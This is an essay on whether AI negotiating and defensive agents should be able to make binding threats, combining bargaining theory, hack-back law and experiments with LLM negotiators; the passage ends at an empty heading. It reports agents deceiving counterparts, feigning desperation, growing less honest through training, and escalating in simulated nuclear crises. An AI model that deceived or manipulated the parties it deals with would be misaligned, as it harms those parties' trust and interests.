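If an AI agent's commitment to retaliate has no off switch, nobody can stop it from acting on a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. A machine that launched a counterattack in response to the same report could have started a nuclear war.

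The company could give the switch to an outside party that may use it only when there is evidence of a false alarm, and not because retaliation has become pointless. This would keep most of the deterrent effect. However, the agent would have to wait while the outside party examined the evidence, and the arrangement would work only if the company could not bribe or pressure that party.

An agent built on a language model could be less dependable than a simple machine, because it might reason about its principal's interests after an attack and conclude that retaliating would waste 10. To prevent this, the developer could train it to follow the instruction regardless, or to value punishment for its own sake. The second option resembles the deliberate corruption that Kavka described, and the developer might find it hard to make the agent punish only real attackers.

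Building an agent doesn't settle the moral question either. Kavka distinguished a driver who speeds to hospital with a patient, and so risks killing someone by accident, from a young man who joins a violent gang, and so risks later killing someone on purpose. The builder of a retaliating agent is more like the young man. If the retaliation would only be wasteful, the builder is risking its own money. But if it would harm innocent people, the builder has arranged that harm in advance, and no other person will later decide whether to carry it out.

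### What can programs gain by reading each other?

Suppose two firms each hold data that the other could use. If both share, each gets 30, and if neither does, each gets 10. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so firms that meet only once will both keep their data and get 10 each.

Programs that read each other's code, as in Tennenholtz's work, can avoid this result. Each firm submits a program that shares data only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Both firms then share their data and get 30 each. A firm that submits any other program gets at most 10, because the other firm's program will not share with it. The two identical programs therefore form a program equilibrium.

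In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed more generally that, with suitable conditional commitments, two players can sustain any achievable outcome in which each gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the other tried to minimize its payoff. These outcomes include both fair deals and very lopsided ones.

An agent whose behaviour cannot depend on the other program must either always share or never share. If it always shares, the other firm can keep its own data and leave the agent with 0. If it never shares, it gets 10. Either way, it gets at least 20 less than it would with two matching programs.

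Making agents unable to issue any binding threats need not cause this loss. Refusing to share with a firm that does not share brings 10 instead of 0, so it is not a costly response. Only the promise to share has to be binding, because a firm whose partner is certain to share would get 40 by keeping its own data. An agent that could bind itself to promises but not to costly responses could still submit the matching program. A developer would prevent this kind of cooperation only by removing all conditional commitments.

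The loss is harder to avoid in the deterrence game. There, the company's program would have to retaliate if and only if the group attacks, and the company loses 10 by retaliating. A company whose agent can't submit this program loses 40 when the group attacks.

An agent that can submit a program that retaliates may still not be safe. The group could submit a program that attacks whatever the company's program contains, and the company's best response would then be a program that never retaliates. These two programs also form an equilibrium, so letting the programs read each other does not determine which side gives way. The outcome may depend on who commits first.

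Matching programs can produce false alarms too. If one firm adds a blank line to its copy, the texts differ and both firms get 10, although neither meant to cheat. A program that checks how the other will behave, instead of comparing texts, is less fragile but harder to write.

### Refusing to pay and blocking an attacker

A defensive commitment can be a refusal to pay ransoms, which involves no attack on anyone. Suppose a criminal group locks a company's files and demands 20 to unlock them, and restoring them without the group's help would cost 40. Once the files are locked, the company saves 20 by paying, provided that the group keeps its word. But a company that is known to refuse is a less attractive target. If ten groups a year attack a company that pays, it loses 200. A company that refuses loses 40 per attack, so it does better as long as fewer than five groups a year attack it.

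The company's commitment to refuse payment is a binding threat, because each refusal hurts the extortion group and costs the company more than paying would. An agent that was literally unable to make any binding threat would therefore pay whenever paying was cheaper. Extortioners who knew this would have a reason to target principals who used such agents.

Yet refusing to pay is much less dangerous to innocent people than striking back. The company can refuse without knowing who attacked it. If its agent mistakes a genuine invoice for extortion, the creditor can send the invoice again or go to court. Refusal can still hurt third parties, such as when the victim is a hospital or the group publishes customers' records.

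Laws in North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying ransoms. A law is harder to set aside in an emergency than an organisation's own policy. But it can deter only criminals who know about it before they choose their targets, and a group that sends the same infected email to thousands of organisations may never check. A company that removes its agent's authority to pay has the same problem.

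Blocking an intruder usually requires no commitment, because cutting off access stops the loss from growing and the company will want to do it anyway. Ending a business relationship after a breach may leave the company worse off, if future trade with the other party would still have been worth the risk.

A party blocked by mistake can normally complain and regain access. Suppose each mistake does 2 units of harm to the company and 3 to the blocked party, while blocking an attack prevents 40. The company can then make up to eight mistakes for every attack it stops before the harm outweighs the benefit, compared with two thirds of a mistake for striking back.

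### May a company hack back?

Striking back at a hacker is mostly illegal for private companies. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation, and in practice these include nearly every computer connected to the internet. The Act has an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but none for victims. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access and has no exception for victims.

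Tom Graves, then a US representative, introduced a bill in 2017 and again in 2019 to relax the American rule. His Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have let victims who first notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt an attack in progress. Congress did not pass it. Even this bill would not have allowed victims to destroy other people's data, so it would probably not have protected the company that wrecked the group's servers.

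A company that gives its AI agent such an instruction therefore risks prosecution. That risk gives the company more reason not to retaliate, so an attacker has more reason to doubt that a law-abiding company will go through with it. To deter anyone, the company would also have to publicise its commitment, which would give prosecutors evidence that it had planned the crime.

One reason to keep the prohibition is that victims often can't tell who attacked them. The Mirai attacks of 2016 came from huge numbers of home routers and cameras whose owners did not know criminals controlled the devices. A company that struck back at the machines attacking it would have hit those owners.

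Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated the work of North Korean hackers. More than two years later, the US Department of Justice charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An agent that retaliates within seconds cannot wait for such an investigation. But retaliation does not have to be fast to deter, because an attacker who expects a loss of 50 next year has nearly as much reason to stay away as one who expects it today.

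The deterrence game also assumes that the attacker won't hit back. In 2006, an Israeli company called Blue Security offered its members a program that answered spam emails by sending complaints to the websites they advertised, in numbers that could overwhelm a site. Spammers responded with attacks on Blue Security that also disrupted unrelated websites, and the company soon gave up the service. If the criminal group's counterattack cost our example company another 60, a single failed threat would cost it 110 instead of 50.

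Some victims have used the courts instead. Since 2010, Microsoft has obtained court orders to take control of internet domains through which criminals directed networks of infected computers. A judge examines the evidence before Microsoft acts, which reduces the risk of harming the wrong people. Disrupting the networks also protects Microsoft's customers directly, so the company has a reason to act even without a commitment to retaliate. An AI agent that cannot make binding threats could still help collect evidence and prepare such a case.

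### Do credible threats make states safer?

States rely more on retaliation because they often have no court that can stop an attacker. But a deterrent works only if the other side also expects to be left alone if it does not attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could give its rivals that assurance if it developed AI powerful enough to threaten their survival.

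One method is for the country to make a public promise, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest argue that the damage would have to exceed what even a very aggressive American government could hope to gain by breaking the promise, and these gains might be enormous. They also warn that a state's aims can change with its leaders or as it becomes more powerful. An AI agent could change even faster, whenever its developer replaced the underlying model, so others might find it hard to believe its threats or assurances for long.

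Experiments with language models give another reason for caution. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. When both sides had shown they meant what they said, the conflict tended to escalate faster.

Three models in one simulation are limited evidence, and they might have been more careful if they had believed that lives were at stake. Still, the deterrence game assumes an attacker that compares 30 with −20 and stays away. A credible threat will not deter an opponent that responds to it by escalating, and a commitment to retaliate would then bind the defender to a fight it could otherwise have avoided.

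## How much does an agent lose in theory if it cannot make binding threats?

A binding threat that works is worth whatever it adds to its maker's share of the deal, and bargaining theory offers a way to calculate this. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier bargaining solution to cases where the two sides can threaten each other.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes Harsanyi and Selten's distinction between fixed and variable threats. A bargaining situation has fixed threats if circumstances alone determine what each side gets without an agreement, and variable threats if each side can choose among several ways to retaliate and bind itself to one of them. An agent that can never make binding threats always has a fixed threat, while the party it faces may have a variable one.

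### How threats change the split

Nash's method has three steps:

1. Each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and binds itself to do it.
2. These two choices determine the disagreement point, which gives the first side *d*₁ and the second side *d*₂.
3. The sides agree on a deal that gives each of them the same gain over the disagreement point.

The equal gain in the third step comes from Nash's 1950 solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If the sides have 80 to divide, 40 each gives a product of 1,600, while 50 and 30 gives 1,500. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists the four requirements that lead to this solution. The chosen deal must not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoffs, must not waste any possible gain, must stay the same if other deals are removed, and must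 give sides in identical positions the same payoff.

Let *S* be the total that a deal would produce and *x* the first side's share. Equal gains mean that *x* − *d*₁ = (*S* − *x*) − *d*₂, so the first side gets

*x* = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

Both sides can foresee this when they choose their threats. The first side wants *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible, and the second wants it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, although both gain from the deal itself. A threat that would hurt its maker by *c* and the other side by *h* if carried out adds (*h* − *c*)/2 to its maker's share, so it helps its maker only if it would hurt the other side more.

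In the supply negotiation, the total to divide is 100. The buyer's outside option is 20 and the seller's is 30, so without threats the buyer gets 45. The buyer could bind itself to move its other orders if the talks fail, which would cost the buyer 5 and the seller 25. This threat would add (25 − 5)/2 = 10 to the buyer's share, raising it to 55.

Now suppose the seller also supplies spare parts for the buyer's machines. It could bind itself to stop supplying them if the talks fail. Stopping would cost the seller 5 and the buyer 25.

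| Who can make a binding threat | Disagreement point (buyer, seller) | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (20, 30) | 45 | 55 |
| Only the buyer | (15, 5) | 55 | 45 |
| Only the seller | (−5, 25) | 35 | 65 |
| Both | (−10, 0) | 45 | 55 |

A buyer whose agent cannot make binding threats gets 10 less than if it could, whether or not the seller can make them. But if neither side can, both get exactly what they would get if both could, because the two threats are equally strong. If stopping the spare parts would cost the buyer only 15, the buyer would get 50 when both sides can threaten and 45 when neither can.

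Each side has a reason to acquire the power to make binding threats, whether or not the other does. If the necessary lawyers, deposits and software cost 4, each side would pay 4 to gain 10. They would end up with 41 and 51 instead of the 45 and 55 they could have had if neither had acquired that power.

A buyer whose agent cannot threaten can still reduce what it loses to the seller's threat. If the buyer finds another source of spare parts, so that losing the seller's parts would cost it only 9, it loses (9 − 5)/2 = 2 to the threat instead of 10.

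### The cooperative-competitive value

When the parties can freely pay each other money, several other solutions give the same answer as Nash's. Kalai and Kalai call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They calculate it by splitting any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so both want the largest total. In the competitive part, each player tries to maximise half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A player's coco value is the sum of its results from the two parts.

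In the supply negotiation, the two sides can earn at most 100 together, so the cooperative part gives each side 50. The next table shows half the difference between the buyer's and the seller's payoffs if the talks fail.

| | Seller keeps supplying parts | Seller stops supplying parts |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's orders stay | −5 | −15 |
| Buyer's orders move | 5 | −5 |

The buyer wants a high number, so it does better by moving the orders in either column. The seller wants a low number, so it does better by stopping the parts in either row. The result is −5, and the buyer gets 50 − 5 = 45, as before.

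A threat in this sense need not be binding. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Each vendor does best at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $300 and $100. Their total earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The coco value gives them $440 and $240, which they can reach if the first vendor then pays the second $160.

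If the talks fail, both vendors go to the beach, which each would want to do anyway, so an agent that could not make binding threats would still get its full coco value here. It would lose only in cases like the supply negotiation, where its best threat is one it would rather not carry out.

The same calculation also gives the amount an extortionist can gain. Suppose a stranger who has no business with a shopkeeper could do 30 of damage to the shop while losing 10 himself. A deal would bring them nothing except peace, so *S* is 0, and the disagreement point is −10 for the stranger and −30 for the shopkeeper. The formula gives the stranger (0 − 10 + 30)/2 = 10. If he found a way to do 50 of damage for the same loss, he would get 20. A party that expects to bargain by this rule therefore has a reason to look for new ways to hurt others. The 10 that the buyer loses when their agent can make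 no binding threats is the same kind of advantage, whether or not the buyer has a good claim to it.

### What does a party gain by committing first?

In Nash's model, both sides choose their threats at the same time. Other researchers have studied what one party, the leader, gains if it can commit before the other, the follower, chooses. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with a small game. The leader chooses the row, the follower chooses the column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

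| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects Up and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower does better by choosing Right, and the leader gets 2.

The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If it plays Down 51 per cent of the time, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader gets 2.49 on average. As the probability of Down falls toward 50 per cent, the leader's average payoff approaches 2.5.

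A leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in its best Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to the strategy it would have used in that equilibrium, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) explain in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. They assume that a follower with several equally good replies chooses the one the leader prefers. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that the full range of the leader's possible payoffs is at least as high as the range in Nash equilibrium.

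Commitment to a single action carries no such guarantee. A football player who must announce where he will aim a penalty does worse than one who keeps the goalkeeper guessing. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, therefore separately measure the benefits of committing to a single action and to a mixed strategy. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, add that, except in games with certain ties, a single action can be the best of all commitments only if it belongs to a Nash equilibrium. So if the leader can beat its equilibrium payoffs by committing, its best commitment is a mixed strategy.

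Mixed strategies are hard to prove to someone who sees only one decision. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they suit cases where followers can observe a leader's behaviour over a long period. An AI agent that handles thousands of similar negotiations might qualify, but one that negotiates a single supply contract for a buyer would not, unless the seller could inspect the agent's code.

Allowing only some commitments can also backfire. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can only commit to choosing from one of several given sets of actions. It finds that if the sets divide the options into consecutive ranges, such as price bands, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none. With other sets, the payoff can fall below the lowest the leader could get without commitment. A developer who lets an agent make only a few kinds of commitment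 therefore can't assume that it will do at least as well as an agent that can't commit at all.

Commitment sometimes benefits the follower as well as the leader. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner separately what theirs was worth. It pays both owners the lower claim, with a small bonus for the person who claimed less and a small deduction for the other. Each owner wants to claim slightly less than the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both make the lowest claim allowed. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that if one owner can commit first, both get the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together.

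### How much of this could promises achieve?

An agent that cannot make any binding threats can still bind itself to pay. To see how much this is worth, suppose the leader in Conitzer's game acts after seeing the follower's choice. If the leader cannot bind itself at all, it will choose Up whatever the follower chose, so the follower chooses Left and each gets 1.

Now suppose the leader promises to pay the follower slightly more than 1 for choosing Right. The follower accepts, and the leader gets 3 minus the payment, or just under 2. The leader can get more if it can also threaten to answer Left with Down. Carrying out this threat would reduce each player's payoff by 1, leaving the follower with nothing from Left, so the leader could persuade it to choose Right with a tiny payment.

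| What the leader can bind itself to | Leader gets | Follower gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Promises | just under 2 | just over 1 | 3 |
| Promises and threats | just under 3 | just over 0 | 3 |

The promise adds 1 to the total payoff, and the leader gets that 1. The threat only moves 1 from the follower to the leader. An agent that can promise but not threaten loses half of the leader's possible gain, but the two parties together lose nothing.

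Promises are not always this useful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a game in which the leader gets 0 and the follower 2 if neither can commit. The leader can't get more than 0 by promising only payments or by committing only to actions. If it does both, it gets ⅓. It has to play an action that lowers its own payoff by at least 1 a third of the time, to make the follower's favourite choice less attractive, and then pay the follower to choose what the leader wants. The follower's payoff falls from 2 to ⅔, a loss four times as large as the leader's gain.

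With two parties, a computer can quickly find the leader's best combination of actions and payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the problem becomes NP-hard when several followers then play a game among themselves, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable again if the leader can send the followers private signals. An agent bargaining with several suppliers at once might therefore fail to find its best commitment, even if it had the power to make it.

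### Does it help to appoint a tough agent?

A principal can also commit itself by choosing an agent whose aims differ from its own. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives as examples lawyers who represent buyers and sports agents who represent athletes.

Suppose the buyer tells its AI agent to count every unit the seller loses as worth 0.4 to the buyer. After a failed negotiation, moving the orders would reduce the buyer's payoff by 5 and the seller's by 25. The agent values this at −5 + 0.4 × 25 = 5, so it would move them. Any weight above 0.2 would be enough. The agent also holds out for more in the negotiation, because the seller's gains count against a deal. It would end the talks rather than accept less than about 38. Under Nash's solution, applied to the agent's own aims, the buyer would get about 66, compared with 55 from an agent that was bound to move the orders but otherwise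 shared the buyer's aims.

If the seller appointed an equally spiteful agent and could stop supplying spare parts, the advantages would cancel out and the buyer would get 45 again. But the two spiteful agents would agree only if the buyer's share was between about 21 and 69, while two ordinary agents facing the same threats would accept any share from −10 to 100.

In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that when people play a game through agents whose contracts everyone can see, suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Subgame perfection is the stricter standard that excludes threats nobody would carry out. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without hurting another. As with programs that read each other's code, these outcomes can be fair or very unequal, so appointing agents does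 not by itself favour the tougher principal.

If the seller cannot see the agent's instructions, it has no reason to offer the buyer 66. But Katz expects hidden contracts to have some effect in most real cases, because principals have other reasons to restrict their agents. Terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk with it can also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For instance, a company might pay its purchasing agent a bonus only for large savings. A seller who knows that such bonuses are common may expect the agent to hold out, even without seeing its contract.

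A rule against binding threats would therefore have to judge losses by the principal's interests, not by the aims the developer gave the agent. Moving the orders serves the spiteful agent's aims, so it doesn't need to bind itself to do it, but its principal still loses 5.

### What does the figure of 10 assume?

The value of the buyer's threat depends heavily on which theory correctly describes how the parties would divide the gain, and Nash's solution is only one such theory.

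| How the parties bargain | Buyer's share without a threat | Buyer's share if only it can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| They divide the gain over the disagreement point equally | 45 | 55 |
| They take turns making offers, and the talks end only if someone leaves | 50 | 50 |
| The buyer can also bind itself to a final demand | 45 | just under 95 |

In the second case, the threat has no effect because the seller already prefers half of the total to its outside option, as in Rubinstein's model. In the third, the buyer announces that it will accept nothing less than 94 and will move the orders otherwise. A seller who believes this will accept 6, because it would get only 5 if the talks failed. The buyer must commit to both the demand and the retaliation. Nash's model allows a commitment only to the retaliation, since the parties settle their shares after choosing their threats.

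Kalai and Kalai mainly recommend the coco value to arbitrators as an efficient and fair solution, and do not present it as a forecast of how people bargain. Games in which players can sign contracts and make commitments have many equilibria, and Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value as a natural one to choose. Their formula works only for two parties who can pay each other and care only about the average amount of money they get.

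Real negotiators also know less than the theory assumes. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the 1950 paper that introduced his solution, Nash assumed that both parties were highly rational, had equal bargaining skill and fully knew each other's preferences. But a buyer may not know that the seller has other customers waiting and might lose only 3 if the buyer moved its orders. Threatening to move them would then lower the buyer's own share by 1, because the move would hurt the buyer more than the seller.

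Better information can be worth as much as a threat. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one vendor earns $1 per hot dog and the other $2, and their coco values are 95 and 145. In a variation, demand at the beach is twice as high on sunny days and zero on cloudy ones, and both are equally likely. If only the first vendor knows the weather in advance, her value rises to 115 while the other's stays at 145. An agent that can't threaten might make up for part of its disadvantage by learning more about the market.

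This calculation requires that both vendors can check the weather afterwards. A seller's true minimum price may stay secret forever, and Kalai and Kalai exclude such cases. The theory is therefore of little use for estimating how often a threat would cause the talks to fail. In the example, the buyer gains 10 if its threat works and ends up with 15 if the threat fails. If the threat caused more than a quarter of negotiations to fail, the buyer would do better on average without it.

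The model also leaves out what happens after the deal. A seller who has given up 10 because of a threat may charge more next year or favour other customers when supplies are short. If this costs the buyer 10 or more, the buyer gains nothing overall from the threat.

Finally, the model leaves out a possible advantage of being unable to threaten: sellers who can choose their customers may prefer a buyer whose agent can't use their dependence against them. A buyer who gets 45 from a deal gains 25 over its outside option, compared with 35 for a buyer who gets 55. The buyer whose agent can't threaten would therefore have to make 40 per cent more deals to gain as much, which seems a lot in most markets but not impossible for a newcomer with many potential suppliers.

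### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

The parties could also agree to ignore threats that nobody would want to carry out. They would work out what each side would do if talks failed and each did its best given what the other was doing, then divide the gain over that outcome equally. In the supply negotiation, the orders would stay in place and the seller would keep supplying parts, so the buyer would get 45 no matter who could make binding threats. The stranger who could damage the shop would get nothing, since he would lose 10 by damaging it. The hot-dog vendors would still get $440 and $240.

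Under this rule, a party can gain by losing an option. In Conitzer's game, the rule starts from the equilibrium of 1 each and divides the best total of 3 into 1.5 each. If the leader could no longer play Up, its better action, the follower would respond to Down with Right, and the leader would get 2 instead of 1.5. Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution with all six of their properties, one of which is that losing an option can never help a party. Any other rule has to give up at least one of the six.

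The coco value avoids this because it lets the follower threaten to play Left, which would leave both with nothing. The leader then gets 1.5 whether or not Up is available. A rule that excludes such threats gives parties a reason to remove inconvenient options before the talks begin, which is another way to commit.

Some games also have several equilibria. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves, and each would want the rule to start from the equilibrium in which the other swerves. The drivers could let a coin toss decide. Economists call such an outcome a correlated equilibrium if each party does best by following the signal, which here is the coin toss. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, but there are even more of them to choose from.

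One side also cannot apply the rule on its own. Suppose the seller has bound itself to stop supplying spare parts if there is no deal, and offers the buyer 35. A buyer who insists on 45 will get −5 if the seller does not give in. A buyer's agent that cannot bind itself to refuse would therefore have to take the 35, unless the seller also followed the rule or could not make binding threats either.

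## Do tougher AI negotiators get better results?

On one theory of bargaining, the buyer in the supply negotiation gains 10 if it can bind itself to move its orders and the seller cannot make a threat of its own. Experiments could test whether real agents gain anything like this, but most experiments on tough negotiators don't test binding threats. One tough agent may have a harsh tone but accept the first reasonable offer. Another may be firm, opening with a high demand and conceding slowly, but stay polite. A third may have locked in an instruction to move the orders and mention this once, in a friendly message. Only the third agent has binding power, and that power is all a blanket incapacity would take away.

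### Aggressive instructions in a real market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants handed over the goods.

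Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, and only one counted. In two copies, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller's agent, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's agent. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku. The averages cover only completed sales, so they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

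Participants with the weaker agent hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

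Some participants asked for hard bargaining, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, but this difference was not significant either.

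This is weaker evidence against aggressive bargaining than it may seem. The published statistics imply a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction on those 56 cents, so aggressive buyers may have saved as much as $3, which is more than the average saving from having Opus instead of Haiku. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted hard bargaining may have differed from the rest in other ways. They were trading ping-pong balls and old bicycles with colleagues, who have more reason to be nice to each other than a buyer and a supplier do. The experiment also did not test binding power, because it did not compare agents that could commit themselves with agents that could not.

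### Dominant agents and warm agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent faced all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so any differences came from the instructions.

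Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own gain). Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one term for another, warm agents also earned more points overall, although they earned fewer in the talks that ended in a deal. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but the two sides together gained less. Dominance did not significantly raise the chance of a deal.

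Results that count only completed deals can make a tough agent look better than it is. Suppose a dominant agent reaches a deal worth 60 to the buyer in half of its negotiations, and the buyer falls back on an outside option worth 20 in the rest. The buyer gets 40 on average. A warm agent whose deals are worth only 45, but who reaches one in 80 per cent of negotiations, also gets the buyer 40 on average.

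The scores also show only correlations. People who write warm instructions may also write clearer ones or know more about negotiation. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), by two of the researchers, proposes a better method, in which experimenters assign each agent a level of warmth and dominance and compare the results.

The agents that did best in the competition used methods that need no threat. The one that claimed the most value tricked other agents into revealing their bargaining positions. Those agents gave it some of the worst ratings, which kept it from winning the overall prize. Before each negotiation, the overall winner planned in detail, working out its own limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93 per cent of its competitors.

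A pleading tone can also help. Bianchi and colleagues found that tactics such as pretending to be desperate could improve an LLM agent's payoff by 20 per cent, according to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026).

### Does holding out pay?

A high opening demand often helps when the other side is an LLM. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agreements between LLM agents depended heavily on the opening offers, and much less on how much each side valued the different terms. The agents could work out what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use this to get better terms. In Anthropic's market, Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku opened at $40 and let a buyer bargain it down to $35, and neither had to commit itself to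 anything.

Selfish offers can also work when the proposer loses little by being refused. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two LLMs and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Groups of three players exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The program estimated which trades the others would accept, proposed the one with the highest expected gain for itself, and updated its estimates after every answer.

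Other players often refused the program's proposals, yet groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the highest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, groups of LLM agents reached 62 per cent and groups of people 59 per cent. The LLM agents made cautious offers that others usually accepted. Each player could make three proposals, so the program could learn from a refusal and try again. But each group contained only one type of player, so the experiment doesn't show that the program would do well against people or LLMs. The experiment also used two LLMs from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

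When both sides hold out, they may never agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, negotiate over road space. One represented self-driving vehicles and the other human-driven ones. Each side claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal once the two claims added up to no more than the whole. They had five rounds to agree, and each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10 per cent. If they failed, a formula divided the road in proportion to the density of each kind of vehicle.

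When Zhou and colleagues told both agents to be aggressive, the agents agreed in only 30 to 32 per cent of trials, compared with 99 to 100 per cent when both were told to be fair. The rate for one fair agent and one aggressive one was in between. Both sides did worse when they failed to agree. With equal numbers of vehicles, each side could have had half the road in the first round, worth 0.5. After five failed rounds, each got the same half, which was then worth only 0.33.

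In these talks, failure was linked more to firmness than to tone. When one agent pressed the other to change its position, the other pressed back 43 per cent of the time in successful talks and 42 per cent of the time in failed ones. But it lowered its own claim 52 per cent of the time in successful talks, compared with 24 per cent in failed ones. That difference is partly true by definition, since talks can't succeed while the claims remain too high. Still, an agent could sound combative and also make the concession that led to a deal.

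Zhou and colleagues also counted threats, giving the example of an agent that tells the other to lower its claim or face a higher one in return. Threats were too rare to analyse, and the agents were not bound to carry them out, so the experiment measures the effects of aggressive aims, not of threats.

Training can produce the same problem. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training LLM agents to maximise their bargaining gains made them stronger but less honest. When both the buyer and the seller received this training, they bargained aggressively, which favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents achieved.

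A firm agent may also lose the deal to a competitor, which no experiment with two isolated parties can show. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which nine kinds of negotiating program competed on each side, and shippers and carriers then chose among the prices they had agreed. One program, which had learned only from isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals as a carrier when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, the share of rounds in which it found a customer fell from 62 to 16 per cent. Several of the researchers work for a freight company, and no people took part, but the result suggests that an agent that does well in one-to-one tests may do badly once the other side can go elsewhere.

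### How do people respond to an AI's demands?

Many agents will face people, who may refuse a profitable offer because it seems unfair. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. The two players took turns making offers, up to three in total. Each refusal cut the value of the first player's share by 40 per cent and the second player's by 60 per cent, and if the last offer failed, both got nothing. If both players cared only about points and knew this about each other, they would settle immediately, with 84 for the first player and 16 for the second.

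People offered more to other people than to the agent. They accepted unfair offers about as often from the agent as from people. But when the agent's earnings could go to another participant, they were more willing to accept its unfair offers, and the two sides agreed sooner. An agent that bargains for a person might therefore do better, without being any tougher, by making clear that its earnings go to that person.

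### Do AI agents give in to threats from other agents?

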